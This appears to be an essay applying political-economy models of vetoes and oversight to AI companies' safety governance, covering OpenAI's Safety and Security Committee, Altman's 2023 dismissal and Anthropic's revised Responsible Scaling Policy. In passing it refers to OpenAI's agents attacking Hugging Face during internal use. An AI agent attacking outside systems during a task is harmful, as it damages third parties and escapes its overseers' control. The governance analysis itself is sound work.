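Suppose the two tasks matter equally, competence varies as much as luck does, and the correlation between a person's two competences is 0.5. Then, for the same total reward, one leader handling both tasks puts in about 26% more effort than two separate leaders combined. This is because the average of two results varies less than one result alone, so a little extra effort is more likely to decide whether the leader stays.

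Voters also learn more when a single leader handles both tasks, because each result is evidence of the leader's competence at both. In this example, a one-point improvement on the first task raises voters' estimate of the leader's competence by 0.47 points at that task and 0.13 points at the other.

The drawback of having one leader do both tasks is that voters must accept or reject that leader for both, even if the leader is excellent at one and poor at the other. With these numbers, the extra information outweighs the lost flexibility only if the correlation is above about 0.62. At 0.5, a single leader works harder, but two separate leaders give voters a better chance of ending up with good people.

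For an AI company, the difficult question is how closely skill at advancing capability correlates with skill at safety. Some skills, such as hiring good engineers, help with both, but others probably don't. A chief executive who is brilliant at getting products out may be bad at noticing when to stop, and a board that relies on one person for both has to accept that poor judgment to keep the product skill.

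In the model, even a board that cares mainly about safety would see a successful product as a sign that the chief executive is a capable manager, and so probably decent at safety too. He would therefore have a reason to put effort into products even though the board didn't value them for their own sake. A separate head of safety, whose job depended only on safety results, wouldn't have this distraction.

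These are inferences, and the model fits AI developers only loosely in two respects. Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita assume that work on one task doesn't damage the other, whereas rushing a launch can leave less time for testing. They also leave out checks and balances, so neither leader in the model can block the other. The model therefore supports a separate safety executive more directly than a veto committee. The SSC reviews safety decisions but doesn't run the safety work, and Altman still answers for both launches and safety.

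### Who gets the job of saying no?

A veto can also change who becomes the reviewer. Soon after OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, Akash (2024) recommended in a forum post, *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, that the chair of the Safety Advisory Group and the head of the team that tests models for dangerous capabilities each have a veto. If either of them thought a model was unacceptably likely to cause a catastrophe, that seemed to Akash a good reason to stop.

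One reader of Akash's post objected that the same people might not hold those jobs if the jobs came with a veto. The proper comparison is between the person a company would appoint to a post with a veto and the one it would appoint without it. A perceptive adviser who has to persuade people may do more good than someone with a veto who doesn't notice problems.

Suppose a company plans ten dangerous launches. An adviser spots eight of them and persuades the chief executive to cancel four. A compliant gatekeeper spots only three but blocks all of them. The adviser stops more launches as long as she persuades the chief executive more than three times in eight. If she succeeds less often than that, the gatekeeper stops more, despite being worse at spotting danger.

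The objection is strongest when the proposer appoints someone to the post, as Altman or his designee does at the SAG. Altman would lose little by appointing a sharp critic whose advice he could reject, but he would have a reason to choose someone more lenient if that person could stop his launches.

Appointment rules can prevent this, for instance by having independent directors choose the reviewer. A veto might then attract better candidates, since a strong-minded expert may turn down a job in which the chief executive can ignore her.

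OpenAI's history gives the objection little support. The SSC became more independent of management when it gained the power to delay releases. But it lost the technical leaders who knew most about OpenAI's models, so it may have become less able to spot a problem.

OpenAI reportedly addressed that weakness in September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano to the SSC, though the appointment is unconfirmed. It would be a revealing case because few people are better qualified to notice safety problems. Christiano helped develop the technique of training models on human feedback while at OpenAI, later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and then worked on AI safety for the US government.

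Even if the report is correct, one appointment wouldn't settle the argument. It would have come two months after the Hugging Face break-in, when OpenAI badly needed to reassure people, and a company under less pressure might choose differently. The rest of the committee could also outvote him.

### The board that dismissed Altman

The main case of an AI company's board using its power over who leads is OpenAI's removal of Altman on 17 November 2023. Four of the six directors dismissed him, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and the outside directors Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Greg Brockman, the company's president, lost his position as board chair and resigned the same day.

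The board named two interim chief executives in three days. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave. By 22 November, OpenAI had announced a deal for Altman's return. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

The directors had the legal power to remove the chief executive but couldn't make the removal last. Employees and a major investor could threaten to move the company's staff elsewhere, which would have left the board with little to govern. In Buisseret's terms, the directors thought they could replace the proposer, here the chief executive, separately, but most of them lost their own positions instead.

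Altman's dismissal is much weaker evidence about safety vetoes, because the board wasn't refusing a particular launch and the SSC didn't exist yet. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner later put more emphasis on safety, saying that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the directors faced a version of the information problem, because they had to judge him using facts he supplied.

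The case also doesn't show that a board can never replace a popular chief executive. The directors gave employees and investors almost no warning and little explanation. A board that could point to a documented record of ignored safety advice might have kept more support, but nobody can tell from one case how much more.

A month later, OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework gave the board an explicit right to reverse management's safety decisions. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed this in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* because it gave directors an option other than firing the chief executive, though he wondered whether they would feel able to use it. Stopping one launch is far less disruptive than removing Altman, so directors are more likely to attempt it. But a veto could keep a poor leader in office if directors block his worst plans one at a time and never ask why he keeps proposing them.

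## When do people outside the company gain?

People outside an AI company gain from a veto when the harm it prevents outweighs the benefit of the useful AI models it delays. In Gratton and Morelli's model, this happens whenever a bad decision does at least half as much harm as a good one does good. Their model describes governments, so applying it to AI companies is an inference. It also leaves out that a rival may release the same AI model, that the harm may come before the release, and that the company may not pay for the harm, all of which matter a good deal for AI.

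### How the model works

The model has a proposer, a veto player and a voter. The proposer and the veto player are each competent with the same probability, and the voter can't see who is competent. Events run in this order:

1. The proposer decides whether to put forward a reform. A competent proposer always has a good one, worth A to the voter. An incompetent proposer has only a bad one, which costs the voter D.
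2. If the constitution provides for a veto, the veto player passes or refuses the reform. A competent veto player can tell good reforms from bad ones, and an incompetent one can't.
3. The voter sees what each of them did. If the reform takes effect, he may also learn whether it was good before he judges them. If it doesn't, he neither gains nor loses, and he never finds out what it would have done.
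4. Each politician wants the voter to think her competent, whether for re-election or for some later job.

In the model, competent proposers always have a reform to offer, so an incompetent proposer would reveal her incompetence by offering nothing. She therefore always proposes something, with or without a veto. As a result, the model does not cover whether a veto makes leaders more careful, only which of their proposals go ahead.

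### An example with 100 releases

Now suppose that the proposer is a chief executive who wants to release AI models, and the veto player is a safety reviewer. Each is competent with probability p. An incompetent reviewer approves a proposal with probability s. The average value of a proposal to the public is then:

Without a veto: pA − (1 − p)D

With a veto: p[p + (1 − p)s]A − (1 − p)(1 − p)sD

A competent reviewer with a veto approves good models for release and blocks bad ones, while an incompetent reviewer may approve or block either kind.

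Let p be 0.6, s be 0.5 and A be 1. Of 100 proposed releases, 60 are good and 40 are bad.

| | Good models released | Bad models released | Average value if D = 2 | Average value if D = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No veto | 60 | 40 | −0.2 | 0.52 |
| Veto | 48 | 8 | 0.32 | 0.464 |

The reviewer stops 32 bad models and, by mistake, 12 good ones. If a bad release does twice as much harm as a good one does good, the veto turns a loss into a gain. If the harm is only a fifth of the benefit from a good release, the public would be slightly better off without the veto. The veto breaks even when the ratio of harm to benefit, D, is 0.375, because the harm avoided on 32 bad models then equals the benefit lost on 12 good ones.

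A board can use the same arithmetic to decide whether to trust its committee. About 27% of the refused models (12 of 44) are good. If a board knew this and still wanted to overturn a typical refusal, it would do better with no veto.

D is an average over all bad releases, most of which may do little damage. If one bad release in a hundred caused a disaster with 1,000 units of damage and the others did none, D would be 10.

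### Why an unsure reviewer refuses

The example fixes s at 0.5 for illustration, but Gratton and Morelli derive it from the reviewer's concern for his reputation.

Like the weak reviewer in Buisseret's model, an incompetent reviewer reveals his incompetence if he approves a dangerous AI system, while nobody can check whether a refusal was right. This makes refusing seem safer for his career, but if incompetent reviewers refused everything, most refusals would come from them, and a refusal would also suggest incompetence.

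With p at 0.6 and s at 0.5, the voter would judge the reviewer like this:

| What the voter sees | Chance that the reviewer is competent |
|---|---|
| A refusal | 55% |
| An approval, with the result still unknown | 64% |
| An approval that turned out well | 75% |
| An approval that turned out badly | 0% |

Suppose the voter has an even chance of learning the result in time. If the voter doesn't learn it, an incompetent reviewer who approves gets a rating of 64%. If the voter does, the reviewer has a 60% chance of a 75% rating and a 40% chance of zero, which averages 45%. Approving therefore gives the reviewer about 55% on average, the same as refusing, so he is willing to do either. If incompetent reviewers approved more than half the time, a refusal would look more impressive and they would all prefer to refuse.

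The voter approves less as results become more visible. When p is 0.6, s falls from almost 0.6 if he hardly ever learns the result to almost 0.36 if he nearly always does.

Members of a safety committee might feel the same pressure if they wanted to look competent and the directors could trace accidents back to their approvals. Gratton and Morelli suggest that judges on a constitutional court may act as if the result of every decision will become known, because their careers are so long. A professor who serves on a committee part-time and has a reputation to protect for decades could be in a similar position. If so, the committee would refuse more of the models it was unsure about.

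Visible results are therefore a mixed blessing once a veto exists. They make reviewers stop more bad models and more good ones. With p at 0.6, the public gains from greater visibility only if a bad release costs more than 1.5 times what a good one brings. (The published proposition prints this condition the wrong way round, but the proof and the explanation next to it have it right.)

### When the veto helps

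Substituting the derived value of s into the formula gives the break-even values of D/A in the table below. The veto helps the public whenever D/A is above the break-even value.

| Chance that the leader and the reviewer are each competent | Results almost never visible in time | Results almost always visible in time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.19 |

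A veto is hardest to justify when competence is moderately common. If most leaders are incompetent, most proposals are bad and refusing them loses little. If nearly everyone is competent, few reviewers are unsure, and those few approve most proposals because they trust the leader. In between, unsure reviewers are common and many of the proposals they refuse are good.

Visibility matters most in the middle row, where a bad release does 0.4 times as much harm as a good one does good. There, the veto helps if results stay hidden but hurts if they come out quickly. Gratton and Morelli conclude that decisions with slow or obscure effects need more checks than those voters can easily assess. Harm from an AI model could well be slow and obscure too.

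The break-even point never rises above about 0.45 at any level of competence. In the model, the public therefore almost always gains when the potential harms are those that AI companies' safety frameworks describe, such as thousands of deaths.

The reviewer's motives also affect the result. Suppose he cares only about the public, so that when he is unsure he approves if the odds favour it and refuses otherwise. In the example, the average value becomes 0.36 when D is 2 and 0.568 when D is 0.2. Both are higher than the values with no veto or with a reviewer who cares about his reputation.

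Gratton and Morelli warn that a well-intentioned reviewer who greatly overestimates D, the harm from a bad decision, will refuse whenever he is unsure. With p at 0.6, this happens once he believes D is above 1.5. The veto then helps only if the true value of D is above 0.6, instead of 0.375. Refusing when unsure is the right choice if D really is large, but it does more harm than good if D is small.

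### If a rival releases the same model

In the model, a refusal leaves the voter where he was. At an AI company it may not, because a rival can release something equivalent. In the example with D at 2, the public gains 0.52 per proposal from the veto. If a rival released an equally useful or equally dangerous AI model after half of the refusals, the gain would fall to 0.26, but the veto would still do more good than harm.

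Competition can make the veto harmful only if the rival's model is worse. Suppose the rival has weaker safeguards, so its dangerous models do 3 units of harm rather than 2, and the company's own release would have kept them off the market. The veto then does net harm if the rival releases a model in the company's place more than about 62% of the time. This result depends heavily on whether the company's release displaces the rival's. If the rival will release its model anyway, the company's release can only add to the danger.

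### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge

Anthropic made a version of this argument when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. It had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if they didn't. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed that promise.

Anthropic's main reason was that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. It argued that if one paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone", in an interview that Futurism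 quotes.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added some reasons that had less to do with rivals:

- **Unclear thresholds.** Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But these tests weren't enough to prove that the risk was high, and a longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.
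- **Politics.** Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as models reached dangerous thresholds. Instead, policy shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
- **Cost.** Anthropic could afford its existing safeguards, but some of the stricter ones might be impossible for one company. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the highest level of protection against theft by states was not currently possible.

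*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, gives another reason. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare it. Any strict veto could create a similar problem, because staff who know that a bad test result will stop the project have a reason to interpret an ambiguous result favourably.

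Anthropic still commits to delaying a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its rivals. The second is when it has strong evidence that every rival that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The first commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so a rival can end it by catching up.

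### Was the change justified?

The critics' main complaint was about trust. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including its promise not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Mowshowitz also described outsiders who now regard every AI company's safety commitments as worthless. If those outsiders are right, any AI company's promise to obey a veto body would be worth no more than the one Anthropic abandoned.

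Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. He conceded that people could easily have thought the policy was more binding. According to Williams and Freund, the original policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened the exception to any case where a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

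Williams and Freund thought the change made it more likely that Anthropic would deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They also pointed out that a pause would have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously enough to act against its own interests, and might have pushed governments to act. A report in which the company admits that the risk is too high but defends the release won't have the same effect. Even so, they came to see the change fairly favourably, because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and preferred an honest policy to one it wouldn't follow.

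The argument from competition assumes that a rival's behaviour is fixed. A refusal that sets the company back might change that behaviour, by alarming governments or making it easier for other companies to justify slowing down, but it might not. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind doubted that any one company could slow down without regulation.

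Later events in 2026 suggest that this is too pessimistic about short stops, since Anthropic and OpenAI each paused some of their training for days or weeks. They provide little evidence about whether a company could hold back for a year. Anthropic had by then clarified in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it would "strongly consider" pausing even outside the two situations it had listed.

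Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the company's Risk Report, a published assessment of the dangers of its models. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the claim that other companies' models pose the danger anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must now both approve the report too. This increases the Trust's power, because it previously only received such decisions.

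This addresses the weak point in the argument, that a chief executive who wants to release a model can nearly always find a rival to blame. But Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, not with each release, so the sign-off may come well after a launch. The board may also be lenient. According to Slashdot's summary of TIME's report, it approved the February rewrite unanimously.

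A veto that covered every serious competitor would remove most of the problem, because no single company would fall behind by obeying it. Anthropic thinks it would be best for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all the leading developers. Mark, on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes an industry body, supervised by a government agency, that could require safety tests before release. Each company would have a seat on its board alongside independent directors. Until something like this exists, competition reduces what outsiders gain from one company's veto. How much it does so depends on how close and how careless the company's rivals are.

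### If the harm comes before the release

In Gratton and Morelli's analysis, a reform does the voter no harm until it takes effect. But an AI model can do damage before it is released, during training, testing or internal use, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

If half of the harm from a bad model occurs before release and D is 2, a veto over releases raises the average value of a proposal from −0.2 to 0 instead of 0.32. The public still gains, but much less, because each of the reviewer's 32 correct refusals prevents only half of the damage.

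A veto before training could prevent all of the harm, though reviewers would have less evidence. If only 30% of them could tell a good plan from a bad one, instead of 60%, the average value would be 0.11. In this invented case, a veto at the start is worth more than one at the end, even though its reviewers are less informed. The result would change if early reviewers did little better than guessing, or if most of the harm came after release.

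Under its current policy, Anthropic deals with internal use mainly by reporting on it afterwards. When the company decides that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misbehaviour or automated research than any it has already analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Its next Risk Report must also review the decision to start using the model. These reports should improve later decisions, but outsiders will already have been exposed to any danger. The Responsible Scaling Officer's duty to approve relevant development and deployment decisions protects them more directly.

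### If outsiders bear the costs

An AI company's leaders answer to directors and investors, who may hardly notice harm to strangers.

The two values of D in the example can describe the same company. Suppose a bad release causes a total loss of 2, but the company loses only 0.2, through lawsuits and lost customers, and it collects the full benefit of 1 from a good release. The company then gets 0.52 without a veto and 0.464 with one, while the public gets −0.2 without a veto and 0.32 with one. Directors who looked only at the company's accounts would be right to reject a safety committee, even though it would benefit the public.

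Losses to outsiders therefore strengthen the case for a veto but weaken the company's reasons to have one. They also affect how the reviewer should use it. A reviewer who counts only the company's losses would put D at 0.2 and approve every model he was unsure about, while one who counts everyone's losses would refuse them all.

Outsiders usually can't punish a leader who ignores the reviewer either, so Stephenson and Nzelibe's case for optional checks doesn't carry over to them.

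Gratton and Morelli also ask which politicians would choose to have a veto. When voters rarely learn the results in time, competent politicians want a veto because a reviewer's approval is evidence in their favour, and incompetent ones don't want one. When results come out quickly, competent politicians would rather do without a veto and be judged by their successes, while incompetent ones want a veto because it stops some of their failures from becoming public.

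If this carries over to AI companies, where many harms are slow to surface, the leaders who most need a veto will tend to resist it, so outsiders can't rely on companies to adopt one voluntarily. But by the same reasoning, a chief executive who welcomes a committee isn't necessarily careful, since he may expect it to cover up his mistakes.

### What users lose when the veto is wrong

When the reviewer in the example refuses 12 good models, both users and the company lose out. Some of these models might have saved people time or money, and others might have protected them, for instance by finding software flaws before criminals did.

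A veto can do more harm than good when the good models it blocks are protective. With D at 2, the veto prevents harm worth 64 over 100 proposals and loses the benefit of 12 good models, so it would do net harm if each good model were worth more than about 5.3 instead of 1. Gratton and Morelli expect something similar in a crisis, when doing nothing may do far more harm than making a mistake, and voters want fewer checks. The closest AI example so far came in July, when Anthropic's models refused to help Hugging Face, though that was because of their safeguards rather than a veto on their release.

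The size of this loss depends on what rivals release. If another company offers an equally good protective model, users can switch to it and lose little. If criminals can already get a dangerous model elsewhere, refusing to release a protective one leaves the public exposed without taking anything away from the criminals.

The loss also depends on how long a refusal lasts, since the company can release the model later. If a model would be useful for a year and a wrongful block delays it by three months, users lose about a quarter of its value. A company can reduce the loss further by releasing the model to only some people. Anthropic, for example, exempts some trusted users from the filters that block dangerous biological and chemical requests.

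### A checklist

| Outsiders gain more from a veto if | Can anyone outside the company observe this today? |
|---|---|
| A typical bad release would do at least half as much harm as a typical good one does good | Partly. Developers describe the harms they fear, and Anthropic must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, but there is no agreed measure of either. |
| Leaders bring forward a fair number of bad proposals | No. Developers don't publish lists of what leaders proposed, changed or withdrew. |
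| Reviewers can tell good models from bad ones | Partly. OpenAI names the SSC's members, but outsiders can't tell how much evidence and staff support they have. |
| Reviewers have nothing to gain from refusing, or approving, when they are unsure | Barely. Some appointment rules are public, but the reasons for individual refusals aren't. |
| Rivals are unlikely to release an equivalent or worse model soon | Partly. Outsiders can compare released models but not the ones that rivals are still developing. |
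| The veto applies before the harm begins | Partly. Company documents describe some reviews of training and internal use, but they are often vague about who can refuse. |
| Reviewers count harm to people outside the company | On paper. OpenAI's agreement with California requires directors to put its mission first, but the SSC's deliberations are confidential. |
| A wrongly refused model gets another test or a limited release | Sometimes. OpenAI announced its limits on Astra's cybersecurity features, but a company can drop a model without telling anyone. |

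## What happens when the veto body and the leadership belong to different camps?

A reviewer who opposes the company's leaders has more reason than other reviewers to look for faults in their plans, but also more reason to reject sound plans. In two formal models, voters can still gain from giving the leader's opponents a veto, but AI companies only partly meet the conditions for this. Both models describe politicians, so applying them to a company is an inference.

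### Allies, neutrals and opponents

If OpenAI's directors choose an ally of Altman to review his next launch, such as an executive whose bonus depends on it, the reviewer may approve it automatically. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) ran this risk in its first months, when most of its members worked for the company.

A neutral reviewer, such as an outside professor, may not look hard enough. Suppose going through the raw test data would take him a week and have a 10% chance of turning up a serious flaw. If he would spend at most five weeks to catch such a flaw for certain, a 10% chance of catching one is worth only half a week to him, so he reads the summary instead.

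An opponent of Altman who valued finding a flaw in a model at five weeks of work, and embarrassing him at another ten, would do the search, since a 10% chance of gaining 15 weeks' worth is worth more than the week the search takes. But she would also gain the ten by refusing a sound model, as long as nobody could show that it was sound, so the danger is that she would obstruct sound models.

An opponent on the veto body can also improve the plans, because Altman's staff will work harder to convince her, unless they decide that no evidence would persuade her.

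### How an opposition veto works

Morgenstern (2004), in *Curbing Power or Progress*, asked whether a veto is worth having when the leader's rivals hold it. His model has a governing party and an opposition party, and each may be good or bad. A good party wants what voters want. A bad one serves a special interest, and the two parties' special interests want opposite things. Events run in this order:

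1. The governing party considers a project that would benefit its special interest. It knows whether the project would help or harm society, and decides whether to propose it.
2. The opposition, which knows the same, approves or refuses the proposal. A bad opposition party loses as much from the project as the other side's special interest gains.
3. Voters see the proposal and any refusal, but not whether the project was a good one. They elect whichever party seems more likely to be good.
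4. The winner decides on a new project, this time without a veto.

The result depends on how much a bad party values the next term compared with getting its way now:

δ = value of holding office next term ÷ value of the present project to the party's special interest

If δ is below 1, even certain victory wouldn't persuade a bad party to give way. A bad leader proposes every project that has a chance of passing, and a bad opponent refuses them all. The veto therefore replaces too much action with too little, which is an improvement only if the leader's favoured projects do more harm than good on average. Morgenstern proves this for projects whose values are spread evenly over a range. (His formal statement has the signs reversed, but the abstract, discussion and proof agree on this version.)

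If δ is above 1, bad parties on both sides imitate good ones to win the election. A good leader proposes only some projects, so a bad leader who proposed more would reveal that he is bad. Without a veto, a bad leader proposes as many projects as a good one would but ignores whether they harm voters. With a veto, he proposes only projects that a good opponent would approve, because she would refuse the worst ones. A good opponent then has nothing to refuse, and a bad opponent also approves, because refusing would reveal his bias.

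When the veto body and the leadership belong to different camps, the veto improves policy without anyone using it. This fits a pattern Morgenstern points to in Germany, where about 75% of the federal government's proposals passed in the 1990s even though rival parties controlled the two chambers.

An invented example shows the size of these effects. Suppose 40% of parties are good, and a good leader proposes only projects worth at least 2 to voters, because proposing loses him votes. Project values are spread evenly, either from −12 to 8, with an average of −2, or from −8 to 12, with an average of 2. The table gives the first decision's average value to voters, calculated with Morgenstern's formulas.

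| How much bad parties value future office | Average project | No veto | Opposition veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | −2 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| Little | 2 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| A great deal | −2 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| A great deal | 2 | 2.0 | 2.9 |

In the third row, a good leader proposes 30 of every 100 projects, so a bad one also proposes 30. Without a veto, the bad leader's 30 are worth −2 each on average. With a veto, all 30 come from the projects worth more than −2, and their average value is 3.

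The table leaves out the veto's effect on who leads next. When parties care little about holding office, voters dismiss some good leaders for proposing worthwhile projects if there is no veto, and keep some bad leaders whose projects the opposition blocked if there is one. In the example, these effects are too small to change which arrangement is better. When parties care a great deal about office, good and bad parties propose and approve projects equally often, so voters can't tell them apart. The veto then improves discipline without helping voters select better leaders.

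Morgenstern also considers an opponent who wants the leader's job but loses nothing from the project. A good opponent then refuses exactly the harmful projects, and a bad one has no reason to refuse any. The leader is also easier to discipline. If 40% of opponents are good, a bad leader stops proposing harmful projects once the next term is worth 60% of the current project to him, instead of 100%.

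### Could the reviewer take the leader's job?

Morgenstern's strongest result applies only when the opponent could win the leader's job and would hurt those chances by refusing good projects. Kolter is a professor who chairs the SSC part-time, so he is an unlikely successor to Altman. If he opposed the company's plans, the hope of replacing Altman wouldn't stop him from refusing all of them. He might still care about his reputation or his seat, but the model doesn't include either.

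A closer match would be a head of safety who hoped to become chief executive. She would want the directors to think she served the company's mission, so she would have a reason to approve sound models. However, Altman could dismiss her before she became a serious rival, unless company rules prevented it.

Several other assumptions may fail in an AI company:

- Both parties know whether the project is good. Tests of an AI model are often inconclusive, so an honest reviewer can refuse a safe model and a biased one can claim to have been honest.
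- Voters see every refusal and bear the harm of bad projects. People outside an AI company may bear the harm without ever learning of a refusal.
- Voters choose between the two parties. A board can replace the chief executive with an outsider, and then the reviewer gains nothing from his fall.
- The parties settle into the best of several possible patterns of behaviour. In the others, bad leaders sometimes propose terrible projects and bad opponents refuse at random, and voters do worse than in the table.

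The version without opposing interests may fit a safety reviewer better, since she usually loses nothing from a launch. But it still assumes she wants the leader's job.

### When an opposed reviewer beats a neutral one

In *Partisanship and the effectiveness of oversight*, Fox and Van Weelden (2010) removed the conflict over aims. The leader and the reviewer in their model both want the right policy, but they care much more about looking competent. A partisan reviewer, meaning one opposed to the leader, also gains when the leader's reputation falls.

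A neutral reviewer has a reason to approve plans she thinks are wrong. If she vetoes one, everyone learns that she and the leader disagree, so at least one of them must be mistaken. When the leader has the better reputation, people will suspect that the reviewer is wrong.

Suppose 80% of leaders and 50% of reviewers are competent, and a bad release does twice as much harm as a good one does good. A reviewer's hunch about her own competence is right 75% of the time. If she thinks she is competent and disagrees with a launch, there is a 56% chance that the launch is right. This is below the 67% needed to justify it, so she should refuse.

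But refusing would lower the public's estimate of the probability that she is competent from 50% to 37.5%, so she approves if she is neutral. Refusing would also lower the estimate for the leader from 80% to 50%. If she cares about damaging his reputation at least 42% as much as protecting her own, she refuses.

The table shows what would happen to 1,000 proposals.

| Reviewer | Bad proposals blocked | Good proposals blocked |
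|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 0 |
| Opposed, with just enough hostility to refuse | 44 | 56 |
| Opposed, and almost as keen to hurt the leader as to protect herself | 51 | 94 |

The moderately opposed reviewer's refusals benefit the public about as much as 30 good releases would, after subtracting the benefits lost when she blocks good models. The very hostile reviewer's refusals are worth fewer than ten good releases, because she also refuses when she doubts her own judgment.

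The exact conditions appear in a 2008 working version of the paper by Fox and Van Weelden. Let π be the chance that the leader is competent, q the chance that the reviewer's hunch about herself is right, and D the harm of a bad decision divided by the benefit of a good one. The model covers values of π of at least a half and values of D between 1 and 3. A refusal by a reviewer who believes in herself is worth having if q is at least

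t = [2 − (1 − π)(1 + D)] ÷ [2π + (1 − π)(1 + D)]

An opposed reviewer then does better than a neutral one in two cases:

- **The neutral reviewer never refuses.** This happens when q is below 1 ÷ (2 − π). Opposition helps if q is also above both t and 1 ÷ (2 + π − 2π²), provided that the reviewer is hostile enough to refuse but not so hostile that she blocks too much.
- **The neutral reviewer refuses too rarely.** This happens when q is above 1 ÷ (2 − π) but below 1 − t. Even a reviewer who doubts herself should then refuse whenever she disagrees, and hostility makes her more willing to.

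If q is above both 1 ÷ (2 − π) and 1 − t, a neutral reviewer refuses too often. Refusing suggests that she is confident, so unsure reviewers refuse in order to appear confident. A reviewer who wants to protect the leader does better, because her loyalty makes her less willing to refuse when she is unsure.

With D at 2, the conditions work out like this:

| Chance that the leader is competent | An opposed reviewer does better if q is | A friendly reviewer does better if q is |
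|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% to 80% | Above 80% |
| 80% | 66% to 83% | Above 83% |

When 80% of leaders are competent and q is below 66%, neither a neutral nor an opposed reviewer ever refuses. The only exception would be a reviewer who cared more about hurting the leader than about her own reputation, and the model excludes such reviewers.

The advantage of an opposed reviewer also depends on what people know when they judge her. If they have already learned for certain whether the leader was right, her refusal can't change their opinion of him. An opposed reviewer then approves everything whenever a neutral one would.

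Fox and Van Weelden doubt that a direct rival for the leader's job would review plans well, because the rival may be too eager to make the leader look bad. They prefer someone who benefits from the leader's embarrassment without competing for the job. In Morgenstern's analysis, the opponent is a direct rival, but voters are judging whose interests he serves, so he loses votes if he refuses unfairly. Directors at an AI company probably care about both competence and motives, so it is hard to predict whether a possible successor to Altman would be a good reviewer.

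The models also make different predictions about neutral reviewers. In Gratton and Morelli's model, an unsure reviewer tends to refuse because nobody can check whether a refusal was right. In Fox and Van Weelden's, an unsure reviewer often approves because she doesn't want to contradict someone with a better reputation. The SSC could face either pressure, depending partly on whether the directors trust Altman's judgment more than the committee's.

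### Does deadlock turn people against the veto?

People may take power away from an obstructive veto body. Forteza, Mussio and Pereyra (2023), in *Can political gridlock undermine checks and balances*, tested this in a 2019 laboratory experiment in Uruguay with 243 participants over 30 sessions.

Participants acted as voters. They read about a hypothetical leader and legislature, each of which always wanted reform, always opposed it, or proposed whatever was right. Participants knew which type they faced and what each proposed, but only the odds that the reform was good. They then chose between two rules:

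- Under checks and balances, reform needed the agreement of both the leader and the legislature.
- Under special powers, the leader decided alone, and participants paid a cost that represented corruption.

Each participant made this choice in 14 scenarios after 10 rounds of training, and their payment depended partly on their choices. The wrong policy cost 80 points. Special powers cost 24 points, or 96 in one of the seven treatments. The treatments also varied the probability that the reform was good (90% or 20%), the frequency of deadlock during training, and the wording. Five treatments used neutral terms, one described the cost as corruption, and one presented the exercise as politics.

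Without deadlock, participants chose special powers about 10% of the time. The table shows how much that share rose when the legislature blocked a reform the leader had proposed.

| Cause of the deadlock | Average gain or loss from special powers when they cost 24 | Increase in the share choosing them |
|---|---|---|
| The leader proposes what is right; the legislature always opposes reform | Gain of 56 | 49 percentage points |
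| Both are biased, and the reform is 90% likely to be good | Gain of 40 | 31 points |
| Both are biased, and the reform is 20% likely to be good | Loss of 72 | 19 points |
| The leader always wants reform; the legislature correctly opposes this one | Loss of 104 | 10 points |

Forteza and colleagues had predicted the increases in the first two rows. For the last two, they had expected deadlock to make participants less willing to remove checks, but it made them more willing, even when removing checks would leave them worse off. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain this, because most participants correctly answered the questions about how the rules worked.

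The third result is less certain than the others because it loses statistical significance if the analysis allows for similarities between people in the same session. The experiment was also too small to show why some participants gave up checks that were protecting them. Each scenario asked participants whether there was a deadlock, which may have drawn their attention to it.

If company directors react the same way, a committee that often blocks Altman could lose its power even when it is right. This is a large extrapolation from participants playing for a supermarket gift card, since directors can read the evidence and question both sides. Still, the risk gives a veto body opposed to the leadership a reason to refuse only when it can explain why.

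### When the opponents leave

Safety and product staff inside an AI company can form opposing camps too. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team until May 2024, when both resigned and OpenAI disbanded it.

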